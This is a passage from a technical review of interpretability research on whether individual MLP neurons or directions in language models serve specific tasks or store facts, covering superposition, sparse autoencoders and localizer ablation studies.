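The count of 200 can include the same neuron more than once, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token. One neuron in layer 19 appears in a circuit at three positions. The count also excludes attention, which runs as normal throughout the test. The test can miss neurons that agreement always requires, because replacing an activation with its average does nothing if the neuron is equally active on every prompt. When Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison with zero ablation, which does remove such neurons, MLP neurons still gave the smallest circuits.

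Chen and colleagues had found that features affected a model's recall of facts much more than neurons did. This does not necessarily conflict with finding a small circuit of neurons, which shows that few neurons matter, not that each has a single meaning. In a 500-neuron circuit for one template, a neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. But one in layer 30 activates positively at the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" and negatively on plural nouns and verbs in other languages.

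It is also unclear how many of these neurons carry out agreement. As with the BLiMP pairs, both sentences require agreement, so the contrast mainly finds neurons that behave differently for singular and plural. Those at the subject mostly seem to represent the noun's number, and those just before the verb mostly seem to represent the verb's number. Such neurons are necessary for agreement, but they may also serve any other task that depends on number.

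### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which require the model to find the state and then its capital. They used no second prompt for comparison here. Instead, they multiplied each neuron's full activation by its gradient, using zero as the baseline activation, and measured the effect on the sum of the five highest logits. They excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared in the circuits for every dataset.

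For the Dallas question, the researchers found 257 neurons that passed their threshold. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were meaningful, sorted them into six groups, and multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. The table adds the role each group would have under the definitions used here and a prompt that could test that role.

| Group | Neurons | Likely role | Test prompt |
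|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2, mainly for Houston and other places in Texas | Factual, for a region | Recall a sports team from Houston |
| Texas | 2 | Factual, for the entity Texas | Recall the largest city in Texas |
| State | 6, including one for statehood | Relation, for a city's state | Name the state containing Oakland |
| Capital | 6, including one for Washington, D.C. | Relation, for capital-of | Recall Japan's capital |
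| Say a capital | 4 | Relation, for capital-of | Copy a capital from a passage |
| Say Austin | 3, including one for words ending in "un" | Factual, for the answer | Copy "Austin" from a passage |

Arora and colleagues describe small sets of neurons as encoding reasoning steps, such as mapping a city to its state. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, which is good evidence that the group represents the result of that step. But a neuron that represents "Texas" does not necessarily map Dallas to Texas. Neurons that did this for any city would be relation neurons, and the most plausible candidates are in the state group. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except that one.

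The evidence for a capital-of neuron is stronger. Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, in layer 23, and scaled its activation between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. This could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of them. The neuron works across states, so it is not specific to Austin or Texas. Whether to call it a relation neuron or a task-specific one again depends on how broadly we define the task, and testing it on the copying prompt would show whether it is used only for recall.

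The match between the groups and the expected reasoning steps is weaker evidence, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by reading their descriptions. They also chose the steering factor for each group separately. It would help to know how often steering random groups of the same size changes the answer.

Their experiment on addition shows why testing only one task is not enough. For each possible last digit of a sum, they found neurons whose scores separated sums with that digit from other sums. One such neuron in layer 28 almost perfectly identified sums ending in 7, but its automatically generated description refers to years ending in 7. The neuron may help the model write a 7 in any context, which would make it closer to a factual neuron than to one for addition.

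### Sorting always finds influential neurons

Sorting neurons by gradient will find some with large effects, even if the neurons have no meaningful roles. Multiplying the gradient by the difference in activation between the two prompts is more selective, because it excludes neurons that strongly influence the output on every prompt but have the same activation on both. The product is still an estimate of influence, though, so sorting by it has the same problem.

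If the effects of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons were random numbers from a normal distribution around zero, the 100 largest would average about 3.8 standard deviations and total about 380. The effects of 100 randomly chosen neurons would usually total between -20 and 20 standard deviations. The top neurons would therefore have a much larger total effect than the random ones on the prompts used to rank them, even though none of them had a role.

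Effects on new prompts are more convincing because random effects would not carry over. The held-out pairs in the agreement experiment therefore matter, even though they follow the same templates.

### Right answers by chance

A model can also answer correctly by guessing, which succeeds a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and attribution then gives high scores to the neurons behind the guess. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) address this by asking each question three times, with the options in a different order each time, and adding up each neuron's scores. A neuron that always favours option B might score 0.2 when B is right and −0.1 in each of the other two versions, for a total of zero.

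Their score uses the probability of the right option relative to the other three, so, like the logit difference, it compares the right answer with wrong ones. An earlier method used the right option's probability among all possible tokens. Doubling the activations of the neurons it selected raised the probability of right options by 139% on average, but also raised that of wrong options by 106%. With neurons selected by the new score, the probability of right options rose by 155% and that of wrong options fell by 23%.

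Li and colleagues call neurons that help with a task "good" and neurons that hinder it "bad". They discard neurons that rank as good for some questions and bad for others. This should remove many answer-specific neurons, since a neuron that makes "person" more likely helps only when "person" is the right answer.

They tested the method on naming types of entity, dividing sentences into phrases, judging sentiment and commonsense reasoning. In LLaMA 2-7B, they changed 100 neurons by zeroing good ones, doubling bad ones or both, which reduced accuracy from 43–60% to 19–28%. Changing neurons selected for high activation had almost no effect, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment, but neither study tested selecting neurons by the difference of means. They report that changing both kinds works best, but they tried mixes from all good to all bad and kept the best result, so the combination could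 hardly do worse than either kind alone.

Guessing gives 25%, so the model may simply have lost the ability to answer multiple-choice questions. In line with this, intervening on 100 neurons shared between tasks reduced accuracy by an average of 39% across all four tasks. Once Li and colleagues excluded the shared neurons, the rest mostly affected their own task. Some interventions helped one task but hurt another. For example, zeroing bad sentiment neurons and doubling good ones improved accuracy on sentiment by 11% but reduced it on commonsense reasoning by 12%.

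Even these more specific effects could come from content. The sentiment questions all quote film reviews and offer the same four answers, so a neuron that responds to the language of reviews could help with sentiment but not with the other tasks. Testing the sentiment neurons on a different question about the same reviews, such as which actor a review mentions, would help show whether their effect depends on the task or the content.

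## The view that superposition makes single neurons the wrong unit

The three approaches described so far all select individual neurons. But in superposition, many neurons carry several features at once, and there may be no correct way to label such a neuron as task-specific or factual. Researchers who hold this view look instead for directions in the activations of a whole layer. One direction might correspond to recalling a capital and another to the text being about Paris, even though both involve many of the same neurons.

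### Why a network packs features together

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The simplest case has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one hidden number $h$. The network can use $h$ for the first feature and give up on the second. Or it can set $h = x_1 - x_2$ and reconstruct the features as

$$x_1' = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad x_2' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$$

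where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first feature is active, $h$ is positive, so the first output is correct and the second is zero, as it should be. The reconstruction fails only when both features are active.

Suppose the features are equally important, and each is active with probability $p$ and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. If the network drops one feature and always outputs that feature's average, the expected squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it packs both, the error is $p^2/3$. When both features are always active, these errors are 0.083 and 0.333, so dropping one is better. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the errors are 0.031 and 0.003, so packing has about one-ninth the error. The ReLU is essential, because without it the second output would be $-x_1$ whenever only the first feature was active.

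In a wide layer, features can point in nearly perpendicular directions instead of opposite ones, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016. A feature with a value of 1 therefore causes interference of about 0.016, and twenty such features together cause about 0.07, which a small negative bias can mostly filter out. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites measurements from four families of open models in which the squared overlap between representation vectors is inversely proportional to the model's width, as it would be for random directions. Width here means the dimension of the residual stream, so these measurements are not direct evidence about MLP neurons.

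Some features may still get a neuron of their own. When Elhage and colleagues made features sparser, the less important ones were the first to share dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that toy models represent more frequent features better, and that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition. A model has to recall facts in a large share of texts, but it rarely needs any particular fact. So we might expect superposition to affect factual features more than task features. This is a guess from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

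### How one number blends task and content

Suppose, as researchers usually do, that a layer adds together the directions of its active features. Write $z_f(p)$ for the value of feature $f$ on prompt $p$, and $W_{jf}$ for the feature's loading on neuron $j$, which is the $j$-th entry of its direction. Then

$$a_j(p) \approx \sum_f W_{jf}\, z_f(p)$$

Averaging over the two contrast sets and subtracting gives

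$$\delta_j \approx \sum_f W_{jf}\, \Delta_f$$

where $\Delta_f$ is the feature's own difference of means. This has the same form as the earlier model of a neuron that responds to both addition and digits. Superposition adds a reason to expect that most neurons have many non-zero loadings.

For example, suppose the task feature differs by 1.0 between the sets, and a feature for city names differs by 0.8 because the target prompts mention more cities. The table lists three invented neurons.

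| Neuron | Loading on task | Loading on city names | $\delta_j$ | $\delta_j$ with cities balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.0 |

Neuron B ranks first although it does not respond to the task. Neuron C responds to the task as strongly as A, but the search misses it because its response to city names cancels the difference. If the researcher rewrites the prompts so that both sets mention cities equally often, A and C tie for first and B drops out.

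With three neurons and two features, a researcher who knew the loadings could also correct the result without new prompts. Neuron A gives the task difference of 1.0, and dividing B's score by 1.5 gives the city difference of 0.8. In superposition, there are more unknown feature differences than neurons, so many combinations would produce the same scores. Knowing the loadings perfectly would then be enough only if just a few features differ between the sets.

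Small imbalances also add up. Suppose every neuron has a loading of 0.3 or −0.3 on 200 other features, and each of these features differs by 0.05 between the sets, in a random direction. Together they shift a typical neuron's score by about 0.2. In a model with as many neurons as Llama-3.1-8B, about 4,600 neurons with no response to the task would score beyond ±0.55, enough to fill the top 1% of the list. Running more prompts of the same kind would not help, because they would have the same imbalance.

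Ablation has a related problem. Zeroing neuron C removes its contribution to both features, so it could impair both the task and anything that depends on city names. The two would then appear to share a single mechanism, even though the model represents them separately.

Researchers who look for directions still need matched prompts. If a researcher treats the differences of means for all neurons as one vector, that vector is the task direction plus 0.8 times the city-name direction. Removing it from the activations would affect both directions.

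### Word pairs spread over several neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They narrowed down the candidate neurons by difference of means, then trained classifiers that could use only a few of them. Among other features, they studied 21 pairs of words that mean something different together, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They compared these with pairs that contained only one of the two words.

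Many single neurons separated these sets almost perfectly but turned out to be polysemantic. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". On 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the neuron's 20 strongest activations came from German words starting with "Schönhe". A neuron can therefore distinguish two well-matched contrast sets and still respond to many things in neither set.

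Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that were each active on "social security" and on many other inputs, so none was specific to the phrase. But the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from all the other word combinations the researchers observed. This works because the neurons' other triggers differ. If each neuron were active on a random 1% of other word pairs, all three would be active together on about one pair in a million.

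Word pairs are particularly easy to pack because only one can end at any token, so they never directly interfere with one another. The result also does not show that the model itself adds up these three activations. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that such classifiers give limited insight into causes.

By contrast, they found single neurons in the middle layers that seemed to be dedicated to properties of a whole text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Zeroing the French neuron in the smallest model increased its loss on French text by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, zeroing one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%, so even an apparently dedicated neuron may be one of many contributors. They also warn that it is almost impossible to rule out that a neuron also activates on some rare inputs.

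If one neuron detects a feature poorly and several together detect it well, superposition is only one possible explanation. A model might have separate neurons for footballers, tennis players and swimmers, and a classifier for athletes would need all of them. Only one of these neurons is active for each athlete, whereas in superposition several polysemantic neurons are active together. But neurons can also be active together without superposition. A classifier for living female footballers might combine separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football, each with a single clear meaning.

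### A search for the neurons behind athletes' sports

*Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts by Google DeepMind researchers, is the most detailed attempt to trace facts through polysemantic neurons. The researchers studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They narrowed the lookup to five MLP layers, which together gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes with two-token names.

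Looking up a name requires more than adding up its parts. If a neuron's response to a name were the sum of its responses to the first name and the surname, then

$$a(\text{Michael Jordan}) + a(\text{Tim Duncan}) = a(\text{Michael Duncan}) + a(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

A neuron that was active on both basketball players would therefore have to be active on at least one of the invented names. A nonlinear neuron can avoid this by being active only when both parts of a name are present.

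The researchers first considered whether individual neurons recognize athletes in this way and then output everything the model knows about them. If so, ablating such a neuron should affect every fact about the athlete. They chose nine facts about Michael Jordan, replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average, and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The effects were moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympics, possibly because both answers are years.

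This contrasts with the results of Yona and colleagues, who changed several facts about a person by intervening on one neuron. They used a different main model, and instead of using an average, they multiplied activations by a negative number, which can have a much larger effect.

Google DeepMind also measured where the model combines first names with surnames. For a neuron, let $E_{11}$ be its average activation when both parts match a particular athlete, $E_{10}$ and $E_{01}$ the averages when only one part matches, and $E_{00}$ the average when neither does. The non-linear excess is

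$$E_{11} - E_{10} - E_{01} + E_{00}$$

This excess is 0 if the effects of the two parts add up. It is 1 for a neuron whose activation is 1 only when both parts are present, and −1 for one whose activation is 1 when either is present. The researchers measured it in the neurons that most directly affect the model's answer about the sport. Typically, about 23% of the excess came from the neuron's own nonlinearity. Most of it was already present in the neuron's input, so earlier layers must have begun to combine the names. The researchers describe this experiment as complex and caution against relying on it too heavily.

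One neuron did have a fairly clear role. It was more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and replacing its activation with the average increased the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It works across many athletes, so it isn't specific to one person. It may help produce the answer "baseball" or respond to the topic in general. But it also seemed to be active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

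The researchers say they mostly failed to explain how the five layers work. A readable account may still exist, but several specific predictions about single neurons turned out to be wrong. The failure is also stronger evidence about facts than about tasks. The model has to memorize the connection between Tim Duncan and basketball because nothing about his name implies it, whereas addition follows a rule with intermediate steps that could show up in neurons.

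### Small networks that memorize names

In a small enough network, we can work out exactly how neurons mix roles. Suppose a network must recognize the full names of eight people, none of whom share a first name or surname, and reject any first name paired with someone else's surname. Give each person a three-digit binary code from 000 to 111. The network has six neurons, one for 0 and one for 1 at each digit position. Each neuron adds 1 if the first name belongs to someone whose code has the neuron's value at that position, adds 1 if the surname does, and subtracts 1. It then applies a ReLU, so it is active only if both names match.

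The network accepts a name if it activates three neurons. A correct name does this, but a mismatched name activates at most two because the codes of two different people differ in at least one digit. The same design recognizes 64 people with 12 neurons.

If a researcher contrasts correct names with mismatched ones, all six neurons seem specific to the task of recognizing people, because each averages 0.5 on the correct names and about 0.21 on the mismatched ones. If the researcher instead contrasts one person with the other seven, three of the neurons average 1 on that person and about 0.43 on the rest, so they seem to store that person's name. Both descriptions are partly right, since zeroing one neuron makes the network reject four of the eight people and has no effect on the other four.

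A network can also solve this task without superposition. It assigns each first name a different positive number and the matching surname the negative of that number, so a correct name sums to zero and a mismatched name does not. One neuron is active when the sum is positive and another when it is negative, and the network rejects a name if either is active. Two neurons can recognize any number of people this way, but they give later layers no information about which person was named.

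When researchers trained a six-neuron network on eight names, it used a mixture of these solutions. A couple of neurons responded to groups of correct names, and others formed pairs that cancelled. A network can therefore memorize more facts than it has neurons without using superposition. A cancelling pair would also complicate a search for factual neurons, because it is inactive on every correct name. Zeroing one neuron in the pair makes the network accept some wrong names, but it still accepts all the correct ones.

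Larger networks can also store more associations than they have neurons. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) trained MLPs to map random input vectors to 32 possible answers. The number of associations the MLPs could store grew in proportion to the number of neurons times the length of the vectors. With longer vectors, the same number of neurons could therefore store more associations, which could not happen if every association needed its own neuron.

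### Superposition and conjunction

A neuron may respond to both a task and a fact because recalling the fact requires both. Such a conjunctive neuron is active only when the task and the fact occur together, whereas a neuron that mixes them through superposition responds to either alone. The table gives invented activations for one neuron of each kind.

| Prompt | Superposition | Conjunction |
|---|---|---|
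| Recall France's capital | 2 | 1 |
| Recall another country's capital | 1 | 0 |
| Copy a word from a passage about France | 1 | 0 |
| Copy a word from another passage | 0 | 0 |
| Non-linear excess | 0 | 1 |

If every country appears equally often in the recall prompts and the copying prompts, the first neuron's response to France cancels, and the remaining difference of means, 1, comes from the task. Balancing cannot separate the task from the fact in the second neuron, because that neuron responds to neither alone. A better choice of directions would not help either, because the neuron already has a single clear meaning, recalling France's capital, which includes both the task and the fact.

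Theoretical work includes examples of both arrangements. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP that assigns three neurons to each pair of a subject and an answer. Given the subject and the relation, the MLP scores the right answer 4 and each wrong answer 1. The construction proves that a memory made of conjunctions is possible, but not that training produces one.

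*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) instead describes facts held in superposition in the vector that represents the subject. A person's vector is roughly the sum of vectors for their birthplace, occupation, language and so on. The MLP receives this vector and the relation being queried, and lets only the matching attribute through. With $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, this takes a number of neurons proportional to $R \log N$. An MLP that matches every exact pair of subject and relation needs a number proportional to $NR$. For 10,000 subjects and 10 relations, ignoring constant factors, that is roughly a hundred neurons compared with 100,000.

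Ravfogel and colleagues found that small transformers learned the more compact solution when trained on invented facts. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new vectors, built the same way from different facts, the MLP answered questions about the new facts without further training. Its neurons therefore worked for any subject and did not store particular facts. In this report's terms, they were relation neurons or task-specific neurons, depending on how broadly we define the task.

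If real models work this way, ablating MLP neurons could reveal clean relation neurons while the facts remain in superposition elsewhere. This could explain why Liu and colleagues found neurons that matter for a relation across many subjects. But a real name usually spans several tokens, so the model first has to combine them into one vector, the step Google DeepMind could not explain. Ravfogel and colleagues report only preliminary experiments on pretrained language models.

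### Sparse autoencoders as a remedy

Sparse autoencoders are the main proposal for undoing superposition. They approximate a layer's activation vector $a$ as a sum of learned directions:

$$a \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $m$ is the number of features, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. A researcher can then compute the difference of means for each $f_i$ rather than for each neuron.

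In the example with neurons A, B and C, a perfect autoencoder would give a difference of 1.0 for the task feature and 0.8 for the city-name feature. The two are now separate, but both are still on the list, so the researcher needs matched prompts or further tests to find out which one serves the task.

In practice, autoencoders reduce the mixing but don't eliminate it. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, listed the 80 most active units for each of several categories, such as nouns and verbs, and measured how many units appeared on every list. In Gemma-2-2B, the overlap for four parts of speech was about 38% for the model's own units and 18% for an autoencoder with about 16,000 features. An autoencoder with about 65,000 features had less overlap on all five datasets.

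They also scored how well each unit's activations separate the categories, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones.

| Dataset | Model's own units | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
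| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The comparison probably makes the autoencoders look better than they are. The "neurons" here are residual-stream coordinates, and there is less reason to expect individual meanings in these than in MLP neurons. A unit also scores 1 if all its activations belong to one category, so a feature active on only a few examples can get a perfect score by chance.

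When Fereidouni and colleagues ablated a category by zeroing the units most active for it, features removed the category more selectively than the model's own units in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Features did better in 38 of 40 when they instead reduced each activation according to how likely it was to come from that category. The features were apparently still too mixed for zeroing them to work better than zeroing the model's own units.

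Standard tests may also miss some of the mixing. Researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature from its strongest activations and then test the description on other text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but is active on only 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens would have about a 10% chance of including any activation, so it would rarely reveal that a description mentioning only Socrates is incomplete.

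Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of autoencoders and found that the features with the largest share of total activation tended to be harder to interpret and more redundant, with several pointing in almost the same direction. An average over all features can therefore look good even if the most active ones are poor. The ten most frequently active features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on each input, and for over 30% in some autoencoders. If about 100 features are active at a time and these ten are usually among them, equal shares would give them 10%, so the median is not alarming in itself. A large share of activation also doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output.

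Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence about task features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They selected the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$ between reasoning and non-reasoning text, in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into non-reasoning text, 45% to 90% of the features became active, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote non-reasoning text that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the features met all of the paper's criteria for representing reasoning.

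Ma and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder's sparsity penalty favours superficial cues. In their simplified model, reasoning text contains one stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a varied part spread over many directions. Suppose the cue has size 1 and the varied part has the same total strength spread over 100 directions, so each is about 0.1. A penalty that shrinks every value by 0.2 and sets anything smaller to zero reduces the cue to 0.8. By their formula, less than 6% of the varied part's energy (its squared size) survives, compared with 64% of the cue's. The autoencoder then has a clean feature for the cue and almost nothing for the reasoning.

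The test is strict because it scores a text by a feature's highest activation at any token, so one inserted word can be enough to raise the score. A feature that represents a reasoning step might also reasonably respond to "therefore". The theory assumes fixed directions at right angles and leaves out how autoencoders learn them. Even so, the experiment shows that a contrast can still select content when features replace neurons.

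Researchers who use features must also work out how the features connect. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, discuss connections that arise as a side effect of features overlapping in superposition. They consider these a central obstacle to getting from explanations of single examples to a general account of how the model works. Neurons avoid the reconstruction errors of an autoencoder, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from neurons were as small as those built from features, which suggests that the extra step of extracting features is not always worthwhile.

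## Does a large mean difference show that a neuron serves the task?

A neuron can have a large difference of means even if the model does not need it for the task. If the model does need it, that may be because the neuron responds to content or wording that the task's prompts share. Ablation can show whether the model needs the neuron, but researchers need prompts that vary the task and the content separately to find out what it responds to.

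### Ablating the units that differ most

Jamaa and colleagues tested whether the units with the largest mean differences matter more than other units. They studied 11 language models and 5 vision-language models (which also accept images), with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They looked for residual-stream coordinates that support arithmetic or theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

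The theory-of-mind localizer compares 10 stories about a person with a false belief with 10 stories about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story involve something that is no longer accurate, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to infer what someone thinks. The arithmetic localizer compares 100 addition and subtraction problems that use numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 problems that use numbers between 1 and 20.

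They averaged each coordinate's activation over the tokens of a prompt and compared the two sets with Welch's t-test. They then zeroed the 1% of coordinates with the highest t-values and gave the models multiple-choice questions. As controls, they zeroed the 1% with the lowest t-values and, separately, a random 1%, repeating the random control 15 times.

Zeroing the top coordinates did not reduce accuracy significantly more than zeroing the bottom or random ones. On MATH, a benchmark that covers algebra, geometry, calculus and probability, zeroing the bottom coordinates reduced accuracy significantly more than zeroing the top or random ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, zeroing the top arithmetic coordinates reduced accuracy more than zeroing the top theory-of-mind coordinates.

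The bottom coordinates have large negative t-values, so their average activations are higher on the control prompts than on the task prompts. Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least activated, which makes the result for these coordinates sound more surprising than it is. A coordinate that averages 1 on hard problems and 4 on easy ones could be among them, although it is quite active during arithmetic. Their formula uses signed activations, so a coordinate that averages −5 on hard problems and −2 on easy ones could be too.

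The comparison with random coordinates is more informative, but the localizers may be flawed. Both arithmetic sets require addition and subtraction, so the contrast cancels any constant response to these operations and leaves responses to difficulty or to three-digit numbers, which appear in every hard problem and no easy one. The photograph stories don't involve people, so the theory-of-mind contrast will also select coordinates that respond to people.

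Each set also has only ten stories. With so few, sampling noise alone would give 1% of coordinates a t-statistic above about 2.6, even if none of them distinguished the two kinds of story. Some of the theory-of-mind coordinates may therefore have been selected by chance.

The tests were not very sensitive either. Two of the benchmarks include images, so only the 5 vision-language models could be tested on them. With 5 models, an average difference is significant only if it exceeds 1.24 times its standard deviation across models. But low sensitivity does not explain why the arithmetic coordinates did more harm on theory of mind than the coordinates selected for theory of mind.

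These results are good evidence against the two localizers, but not against the existence of neurons for social reasoning. Han and colleagues selected MLP neurons by attribution and found some whose ablation impaired social reasoning more than other abilities.

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) also compares localizer units with random ones. It disturbs units in multimodal models to reproduce the mistakes that people with aphasia, a language disorder, make when naming pictures. Disturbing random sets of units matched the patients' results just as well as disturbing sets of the same size chosen with a localizer. The comparison pooled results over patients, so it could have missed differences for individual patients.

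### Units with very large activations

Ablating selected units can also do more harm than ablating random ones for reasons unrelated to the task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) raises this objection to the original language localizer. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Even storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model's performance, so zeroing them should be worse. If a localizer tends to select outliers, the damage from ablation does not show that it found a language network.

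The language localizer ranks coordinates by t, which, like Cohen's $d$, does not depend on activation scale, so outliers do not rank higher just because they are large. But the localizer will select an outlier that responds consistently to any difference between the two sets. A random 1% of coordinates has only a 1% chance of including that outlier, so random ablations would usually leave it intact.

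Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who used a similar procedure for grammar, provide some evidence against outliers as the main explanation. They also replaced the selected coordinates with their average activations. This leaves an outlier close to its usual large value, yet accuracy still fell more than it did for random coordinates. No coordinate in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 grammatical phenomena, whereas an outlier that dominated every contrast might be. The most widely shared coordinate, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. Gemma also had the largest drop in accuracy, so outliers may still have contributed there.

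Outliers cannot explain why the top coordinates in Jamaa and colleagues' study did no more harm than random ones, but they could explain why the bottom coordinates did more harm on MATH, or why the arithmetic coordinates did more harm on theory of mind. Matching the random coordinates to the selected ones by activation size would be one way to check this.

### Theory-of-mind units in 20 models

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, reached a more positive conclusion about theory of mind. They used GPT-5 to write 1,400 short texts, 100 per condition, modelled on materials from brain-imaging studies. They combined these into eight localizers and applied them to 20 models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families.

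GameBeliefs, one of the localizers, uses closely matched target and control prompts. In one example, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro, and Ben rejects it. Both prompts tell this story, but the target prompt asks what Ben believes about the offer, and the control prompt asks how much money he will have. A coordinate that responds to people or money should be about equally active on both.

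They recorded residual-stream coordinates at the last token before the answer and selected those with a significant t-value, positive or negative. If more than 1% of coordinates passed, they kept the strongest 1%. As a control, they ablated the same number of coordinates with t-values closest to zero. They tested each model on 19 to 24 datasets where it scored above chance. The datasets covered theory of mind and pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker implies, for example through irony.

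Zeroing the selected coordinates reduced accuracy on theory of mind by 0.25 in the regression (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35). The reduction was 0.06 larger than for the control coordinates (interval 0.02 to 0.11). If these figures are changes in log-odds, as is usual in this kind of regression, a model with 70% accuracy would fall to about 64.5% with the selected coordinates zeroed and about 66% with the controls zeroed. So zeroing the control coordinates, which did not respond to the contrast, did roughly three quarters as much damage.

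| Study | Ablated coordinates | Control | Extra harm from the selected coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaa and colleagues | Highest t | Random, 15 draws | Not significant |
| Jamaa and colleagues | Highest t | Lowest t | Not significant, and less harm on MATH |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Strongest t in either direction | t closest to zero | About 1.4 percentage points at 70% accuracy |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Highest t, using absolute activations | Random, 4 draws | 5.9 percentage points |

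The two theory-of-mind studies may not conflict, because Jamaa and colleagues could easily have missed a difference of 1.4 points with 11 models. Their random control is also stricter in one respect, because a random set includes some coordinates that respond to names, people or the form of a question. Coordinates with t-values close to zero are less likely to respond to these features if the two sets of texts being contrasted differ in them. The selected coordinates might therefore do more harm than those with t-values close to zero simply because they respond to more of the text. A stronger control would use coordinates selected with an unrelated contrast, as Jamaa and colleagues did when they tested the arithmetic coordinates on theory of mind.

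The evidence that the coordinates are specific to theory of mind is weak. Ablating them did not credibly reduce accuracy on two general language benchmarks. However, the estimated effect was 0.13, and its interval of −0.10 to 0.35 includes both zero and the 0.25 found for theory of mind.

In a further test, ablating the coordinates from some of the localizers impaired entity tracking about as much as theory of mind. Entity tracking means following where things are, such as which object is in which box. Predicting where someone will look for lost keys requires both entity tracking and an understanding of beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on entity tracking.

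The advantage over the control also came mainly from GameBeliefs and two localizers based on false beliefs and similar mental states. A localizer based on moral intentions did not show this advantage, although its prompts were paired as closely as those in GameBeliefs. Closely matched prompts therefore do not guarantee that the selected coordinates matter more than others.

### Rankings by activation and by ablation

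The studies so far ablate thousands of units together, so they cannot show whether the top-ranked unit matters. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings of single units in five models. It uses "neuron" to mean one dimension of an attention head's output, not an MLP neuron.

Their prompts give a website's domain name and IP address, then ask for one of them, so the model only has to copy the answer. In each model they found one to nine attention heads that matter for this task, then ranked the dimensions within those heads in two ways.

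The causal ranking zeroes one dimension at a time and measures the drop in the log-probability of the answer's first token. The correlational ranking uses only activations at the last token, sorted into eight bins. It measures how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for network information or is an ordinary arithmetic question. Like a difference of means, this measure, called information gain, gives high scores to dimensions that distinguish two sets of prompts, whether or not they affect the answer.

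The top dimension is the same in both rankings for only one of the five models. Kadir and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognize network prompts using only the top causal dimension. The table gives each classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random network prompt above a random non-network prompt. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Heads searched | Top dimension in the two rankings | AUC, original data | AUC, new data |
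|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | Same | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Different, same head | 0.665 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | Different, same head | 1.000 | 0.866 |
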